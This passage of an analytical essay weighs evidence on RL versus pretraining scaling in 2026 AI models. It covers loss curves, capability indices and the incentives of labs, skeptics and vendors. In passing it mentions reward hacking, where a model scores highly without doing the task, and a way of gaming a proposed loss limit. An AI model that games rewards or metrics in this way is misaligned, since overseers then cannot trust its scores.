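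The figures also don't show what the next tenfold increase in RL compute would bring. The closest comparison is between o1 and o3, because OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times more compute than o1. o3 scored 6.5 points higher on AECI and 4.5 points higher on the public index. If the tenfold increase was all in RL, these gains are a generous estimate of its effect, since o3 also had longer reasoning and tools. One comparison cannot establish a trend, and the next tenfold increase might bring a smaller gain, or a larger one if the methods improved.

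### Pretraining improves again in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly while the debate over RL's limits was at its height. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4 to 10 times.

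The slow rate before 2026 averages two very different periods. According to overfeed.news, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Apart from GPT-4.5, it then hardly changed for almost three years. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a year apart, so the 2026 rate is about twice the rate between those two models, which is still remarkable but much less extreme than a factor of seven.

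Anthropic's loss fell more steadily. It went from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. It stayed there until February 2025 and then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.025 a year. By November, Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.043 a year since April. Anthropic's rate of decline also increased, but it less than doubled.

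In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw offers an explanation that fits this difference. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so this was long enough to scale up again using chips it already had. gw thinks the default explanation should be that delayed research and unused compute arrived together. Anthropic had no comparable backlog, so one would expect a gentler bend in its curve.

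If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up in 2026, its loss will probably not keep falling at that year's rate, because those gains can't be repeated. OpenAI expects further gains and suggests that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. Its unreleased model has already reached a loss of 0.732.

Ord raised the more basic doubt that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, partly because OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

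Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with a larger vocabulary, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 900. Two models that predict the whole file equally well could then have losses of 0.90 and 1.00 per token, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. An uncorrected switch would make GPT-4o look worse than it was and could conceal some progress after GPT-4. It would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which OpenAI built on the same base model. A tokenizer change could explain the 2026 bend only if OpenAI had switched again.

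The choice of test text could also matter. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from choosing how much code to include in the training data. A developer who included more would probably improve the model's loss on code more than its performance elsewhere. But Anthropic's loss, measured on different code, also fell faster in 2026, so OpenAI's choice of test is unlikely to explain the whole bend.

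Raschka also wants to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. Without that chart, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

### Dividing the gains of 2026

Base models improved in 2026, so RL alone cannot explain that year's gains. But better pretraining doesn't obviously explain them either. According to 机器之心, the METR analysis found that the rise in ECI scores had sped up much less than the fall in loss.

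A rough calculation from the AECI table gives the same result. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, about five times as much. At the same rate, better pretraining alone would have added about 50 points, but the actual gain from all causes was 27.

The exchange rate may not be constant. An ECI point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so 10 points may be harder to gain at one level than at another. Loss on code may also be a poor predictor of performance on other tests.

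Skeptics could instead argue that RL and longer reasoning began to contribute less at about the time pretraining began to contribute more. OpenAI's rate of progress is compatible with this. Its models gained 22 AECI points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss barely changed, and 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when it fell sharply. The rate therefore fell from about 24 points a year to 17. But the first period included the switch to long reasoning, which a company can make only once, so some slowdown was likely even if the returns to RL compute held steady.

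Anthropic's 2026 models show that training after pretraining still made a difference:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

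Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost the same loss. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, and Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the August model with nearly the same loss. Across the whole table, though, models with lower losses mostly have higher scores. Pretraining and RL both seem to have contributed, but the table can't separate their contributions, because a better base model can also raise the return on RL, as Shen and colleagues found with chess.

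Very small differences in loss deserve little weight. Kaplan points out that a developer can change the reported loss, for example by altering how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without making the model worse after RL. The 0.002 difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could therefore come from training settings. The same caution applies to o1 and o3, but no plausible change of this kind would explain why GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3.

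### When progress sped up

Progress on broader measures of capability also sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and it dates the change, a 90% increase in pace, to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

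Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and a greater focus on RL, though the estimated break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. In the public scores, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had raised the record from 128 to 132 by late May. The uncertainty range for its score is 125 to 134, and few models set records, so the date of the break is approximate. The scores after September 2024 support the link with reasoning models better than the estimated date does.

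Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a more thorough test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On three of the measures (ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index Epoch AI built from several maths tests), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

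The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at this kind of task, which would support the view that RL mainly improves performance on the kinds of tasks it trains on. The evidence is limited because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

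Epoch AI could not separate the causes of the acceleration any better than the loss comparisons do, because developers began using more RL, more inference compute and long chains of thought within the same few months. The acceleration coincided with all three changes, so it might have come mostly from one or required all of them together.

nostalgebraist got more from the timing by comparing the two companies. The acceleration of the whole frontier in 2024 was really OpenAI's, since OpenAI then overtook the other companies and set most of the records. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025, and because it had already been a little higher than OpenAI's, Anthropic moved into the lead.

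Many people credit RL for the first acceleration and coding agents that help with AI research for the second. nostalgebraist objects that if two separate causes had each doubled the speed of progress, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor. The simplest explanation is that both companies adopted large-scale RL for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later.

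The public scores broadly fit this account. OpenAI's scores rose about 10 points in the 26 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, jumped 14 more with o1, and then rose another 10 in the 12 months from o1 to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose 17 points in the 17 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025, and 20 in the year after that, reaching 164 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's scores therefore rose about 1.6 times as fast in the later period. This is somewhat less than the doubling nostalgebraist sees, though the ratio depends heavily on which models one chooses as end points.

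The losses of Anthropic's models give the argument some further support. On average, the loss fell no faster between February 2025 and April 2026 than in 2023 and early 2024, so better pretraining does not obviously explain a speed-up in late 2025. Because this is an average, the loss could still have fallen sharply near the end of the later period.

Two facts fit nostalgebraist's account less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025 and gained 7.5 points on its predecessor in four months. Anthropic's next two releases of larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, together added only about 2 points over the following six months, so the early jump barely changed the longer trend. The account holds only if Anthropic used RL on a small scale at first and on a large scale later, which is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

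OpenAI's progress also seems to have sped up a second time. It gained 14 points in less than a year between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 10 in the year before. This acceleration coincided with the fall in its pretraining loss. Coding agents may have helped cause that fall, so nostalgebraist's argument does not rule them out as a cause of progress in 2026.

### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

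In October 2025 Ord predicted that reasoning might make one more jump before cheap RL scaling ended. He based this on the shallow slope of the o1 and o3 curves and the rising cost of RL. At the time, GPT-5 Pro had the best public ECI score, 150. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, according to Jaeho Lee's Epoch AI analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

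A gain of 16 points is about one jump if a jump is the size of the step from GPT-4o to o1. But Ord was forecasting the effect of another tenfold increase in RL compute, and the previous tenfold increase, from o1 to o3, had brought 4.5 points. By that standard, the frontier has made about three and a half jumps since his forecast.

More RL compute alone could not have produced these gains at the old rate of return. They would have required three and a half tenfold increases in RL compute, or about 3,000 times as much. A developer that already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining would have had to increase its total training compute about 1,500 times. No company came close to that, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less total compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, released in 2025.

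The gains must therefore have come largely from better base models, better RL methods and tasks, or better use of inference compute. All of these are consistent with Ord's arithmetic, which covers the effect of adding RL compute when the methods and the base model stay the same. Progress that depended on better pretraining would even fit his view that adding RL compute alone was becoming an inefficient way to improve models.

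Other evidence fits less well with the idea that gains from RL were running out. Epoch AI had forecast that RL compute would catch up with total training compute by the spring of 2026. If it did, its growth should have slowed. If that growth had been the main cause of progress, scores should then have risen more slowly too, but they did not. Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5 also suggests that developers could still improve models substantially after pretraining. Ord could reply that pretraining sped up just when RL should have slowed down, which would hide the effect he predicted.

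The same change complicates his broader suggestion that the field might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Falling losses show that pretraining had not reached its limit. If the gains came from larger runs, they are evidence against his suggestion, but Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the growth in capabilities, and gw credits a mixture of delayed research and unused chips. The loss charts have no compute axis, so they can't show whether larger runs produced the gains.

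Ord's narrower forecast was about price, and neither company has published how much it spent on RL for any 2026 model. OpenAI's published losses and scores are compatible with RL compute having grown a hundredfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or hardly at all.

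## The interests and information behind each position

Without published RL budgets, outsiders judge many claims partly by who makes them. The people with the most knowledge work for companies that gain when investors expect further progress. Most of the skeptics have no access to frontier training runs, and some have companies or research programmes built on other approaches.

An interest makes a statement less informative without making it false. Bayes' rule shows why:

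odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

A company's interest in whether RL keeps scaling is a reason to look for evidence it doesn't control, but not a reason to believe the opposite of what it says. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 90% chance of announcing that RL is still scaling if this is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The announcement then multiplies the odds that RL is still scaling by only 1.5. If the same company has a 30% chance of admitting to a plateau when there is one and a 2% chance when there isn't, an admission multiplies the odds of a plateau by 15.

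### What developers gain

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public on Nasdaq. Its *Announcements* page lists 10 November as the start of its presentations to investors. Among its competitors, SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, went public in June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

Anthropic's revenue depends on releasing better models often. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. A plateau in RL would quickly hurt that revenue unless improvements in pretraining made up for it.

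Anthropic has also committed to pay cloud providers $475 billion or more for computing, or up to $750 billion with chip leases included, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It owes much of this regardless of demand, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. At that rate, the commitments equal 7 to 11 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs investors and customers to expect much more growth.

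Optimism about future models also helps with recruitment, because researchers who can choose their employer have a reason to prefer one whose methods they expect to keep working. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, reports that Anthropic hired co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the president of Microsoft's AI platform.

A share sale also forces a company to disclose bad news. Anthropic told investors it expected revenue growth to slow and might have to cut prices. A company can be sued over a misleading prospectus, so it has more reason to be careful there than in a podcast interview.

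### What developers can see

Developers know how much compute each run used, which runs failed and how performance changes with compute on tasks they never discuss in public. They also choose what to release. A company that trains on hundreds of kinds of task can publish the curve for one maths contest, and it can leave the numbers off the compute axis, as OpenAI did with o1.

Alibaba's Qwen team reported using fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a SemiAnalysis article by Dylan Patel and AJ (2025). The small number suggested that RL needed little data, but the team had chosen those questions by strict rules, which probably took a lot of extra computation. The team did not publish the number for a second stage, which covered more than 20 fields. Patel and AJ think it withheld that number because it wanted to look efficient.

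Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy even when disclosure would support their case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's explanation of that model's unusually large gains. After interviewing the staff involved, Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were "research-sensitive", though it gave external reviewers more information.

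If Anthropic is right, coding agents did not cause the jump to Mythos Preview. This favours nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic's faster progress had another source. But "human research" could mean better RL, better pretraining or both, and only people with access to the details can tell which.

Anthropic's interests in this case are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to speed up AI research, so crediting people instead of AI conflicts with what it tells investors. But Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace of progress, and a finding that AI had produced the gains would have brought the company closer to it.

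Anthropic has since decided that it has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company bases this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. According to a document published a day earlier, Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the earlier document concerns a single model and the decision concerns the direction of the company's research. Outsiders can test Mythos 5.2 but cannot inspect the unreleased work behind Anthropic's expectations for future models.

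### Policy aims

Some of the best-known statements about RL were made in arguments over policy. Amodei's January 2025 remark about small RL budgets helped his case for American export controls on chips, which also restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

DeepSeek's published training details and SemiAnalysis's reporting showed that the remark was also well founded. It was unflattering to the American companies because it implied that their lead in reasoning had been cheap to match. A reader who dismissed the remark because of Amodei's policy aims would have been wrong about RL budgets.

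The two loss disclosures of late 2026 were part of a dispute over how to limit AI development. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A limit in that range would soon affect OpenAI itself, whose best unreleased model had reached 0.732. At the 2026 rate of decline, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

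The limit could affect Anthropic even sooner if nobody adjusted the measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Every Claude model since the first in 2023 has a loss far below 0.68 on Anthropic's own test text. The companies would therefore need a shared test and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

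Each company's view of RL fits its position in this dispute. If pretraining is the main source of intelligence, as Pachocki argues, a limit on loss would restrain most gains in intelligence. Kaplan argues that RL adds a great deal, in which case the same limit would miss many of those gains. This match doesn't show whether the belief or the policy came first. Pachocki was open about the most damaging weakness of his own proposal, which is that it doesn't cover advances outside pretraining.

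Outsiders have policy aims too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover wrote *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that considers a slowdown urgent. They think it plausible, though they give no measurements, that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is one of the most optimistic views of RL's potential, and it supports their case for limits that cover more than pretraining.

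A limit on how low a model's loss may go would need outside auditors, because companies would have an incentive to make their models' loss look worse. For example, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be very capable. That trick would be easy to spot, but a company could find subtler ways to stay within the limit. A loss figure published voluntarily is therefore better evidence than the same figure would be under such a limit.

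### Statements against interest

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The data also showed the long period in which OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, which the company had no obvious reason to publicize. Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for publishing "at a real cost to itself" and quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who told OpenAI that it had shared more than Anthropic had. Twelve days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own curve, which Kaplan called responding in kind. Rivalry, which usually encourages secrecy, seems to have led to more published evidence in this case.

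Google DeepMind is a less clear-cut example. In October 2026 it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although investors might have preferred to hear the opposite. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The company may have been measuring different things, or its situation may have changed. Both statements bear on how much recent progress one can credit to coding agents, though neither was about returns to RL.

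Skeptics have also made concessions. Ord revised his essay in November, and Patel moved his date for superintelligence earlier. Both changes made each man's previous position look too pessimistic, and they carry more weight than repeating the original arguments would.

### What skeptics and analysts have at stake

Several prominent critics run companies that would benefit if the leading developers' approach stalled, including Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence and Sutton at Oak Lab. Yann LeCun, who has long doubted that language models can reach human-level intelligence, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that works on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change. All three will find it easier to raise money and hire researchers if people think current methods are reaching their limits.

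But people often found companies because of what they already believe. Sutton argued for learning from experience for decades before Oak Lab existed, so he can hardly hold that view because of the company. These critics have also taken a risk by committing their careers to alternatives, much as developers have by buying chips.

Andrej Karpathy was running an education company, Eureka Labs, when he criticized RL in October 2025. He had worked at OpenAI on mid-training and synthetic data until 2024, so he knew more about frontier methods than most critics, though his knowledge was no longer current. According to 凤凰网科技, he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 to build a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, and in July he denied a rumour that he had left. He now has a stake in Anthropic's success and can see its results, so readers would need to weigh what he says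 about RL today differently from what he said in 2025. His choice of pretraining over RL is consistent with his earlier criticism, but one person's choice of job is weak evidence.

Ord is a philosopher with no product to sell. He wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on risks to humanity's survival, and his professional interest is in how societies govern AI. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a January 2025 working draft for the initiative that later published Ord's essay, Caputo (2025) argued that planned laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China rested largely on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to better AI. If developers were turning to reasoning instead, those laws would target the wrong thing.

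Ord's conclusion that RL scales poorly implies slower progress, which would give governments more time. Someone worried about AI risk might welcome that, but might also fear that it would make governments less willing to act, so his interest doesn't clearly favor either conclusion. His lack of access to OpenAI's data matters more, because he had to estimate the slope of RL scaling from two OpenAI charts and could not check whether the company's later runs had followed it.

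Epoch AI is independent of the developers but has worked for one of them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the maths benchmark that Epoch AI built, and has access to most of its problems. Epoch AI acknowledged this publicly only after OpenAI had used the benchmark to present o3. This matters for Epoch AI's reply to Ord, which compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath to show how much the cost of reasoning had fallen. A similar fall on a benchmark that OpenAI had never seen would be stronger evidence.

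Forecasters also have reputations to protect. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* contains a public bet that Anthropic's timeline will be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. The article specifies what its author expects instead, including AI that roughly doubles the speed of research engineering inside frontier companies, which makes it easy to hold the author to the forecast. It also warns that a developer could keep its most powerful models to itself. That would delay any verdict based on public evidence, and Anthropic's staff would know the result before outsiders did.

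### Sellers, research firms and podcasts

Much of what the public hears about RL comes from people who neither train frontier models nor study them independently. Companies that sell RL environments earn more if developers keep scaling RL, especially if each new skill needs its own environment. Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake were getting "huge amounts of business" from AI companies that needed experts to write questions and marking schemes.

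These sellers also produce some of the evidence. Mechanize sells environments, and its estimate that attempts at a single task can use $2,400 of compute makes it look sensible to pay more for each one. Surge AI has a similar interest in the results Mehta and colleagues obtained with its tasks. But Mehta and colleagues used an open model and named benchmarks, so other researchers could try a similar experiment with another supplier's tasks.

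SemiAnalysis sells research to subscribers, including investors, who want to know where money will go next. In the June 2025 article, Patel and AJ called the opportunity in RL "massive" and suggested that RL might be the last new method needed before human-level AI. They also included much that a promoter would have left out, such as a description of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, and a warning that RL needs larger engineering teams than pretraining does.

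Labelbox, one of the sponsors of Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei, advertised its RL tasks and environments in the episode's notes. Patel still pressed Amodei on why such environments should be needed at all, although the sponsorship might have discouraged criticism of them.

### What spending reveals

A company's spending is more credible than its optimistic statements because it loses the money if it is wrong. Kedrosky notes that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its compute commitments, so they are good evidence that its leaders expect to need the chips. They are much weaker evidence about RL, since Anthropic could use the same chips to pretrain models or serve customers if RL stopped improving models.

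In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its models. At the price implied by Epoch AI's estimates for R1's RL stage (6 × 10²³ FLOP for $1 million), a complete training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million. Anthropic's research spending for those six months would pay for nearly 60 such runs.

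Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless Anthropic's costs are many times higher than this estimate, most of its research compute must have gone into experiments, synthetic data, abandoned runs and models it had not yet released. This suggests that Anthropic values searching for better methods more than making each final run as large as possible, which fits Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has mattered most. But the filing does not divide the $9.7 billion between pretraining and RL.

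Anthropic had the money for larger runs. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. In February, Patel had asked whether it was buying too little compute for a company that expected AI to match a country of geniuses within a few years. A skeptic can take the unspent cash as a sign that Anthropic doubted the returns to a much larger run. But Anthropic also has large bills to pay in future years, and data centers take time to build. A company can believe that the next model will be far better and still avoid a purchase that would ruin it if demand arrived a year late.

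Purchases that are useful mainly for RL, such as training environments, would be better evidence of what developers expect from RL, because a developer that lost faith in it would have much less use for them. The business that Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake were winning in 2025 shows that developers were willing to pay for the material RL needs. Neither SemiAnalysis's report nor the published accounts of Anthropic's filing gives a total for this spending, so outsiders can't see whether it has kept growing.

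xAI made the most visible bet on RL with Grok 4, which is strong evidence that the company believed in scaling it. But the model had no clear lead over smaller rivals, so xAI may have been sincere and still have overpaid.
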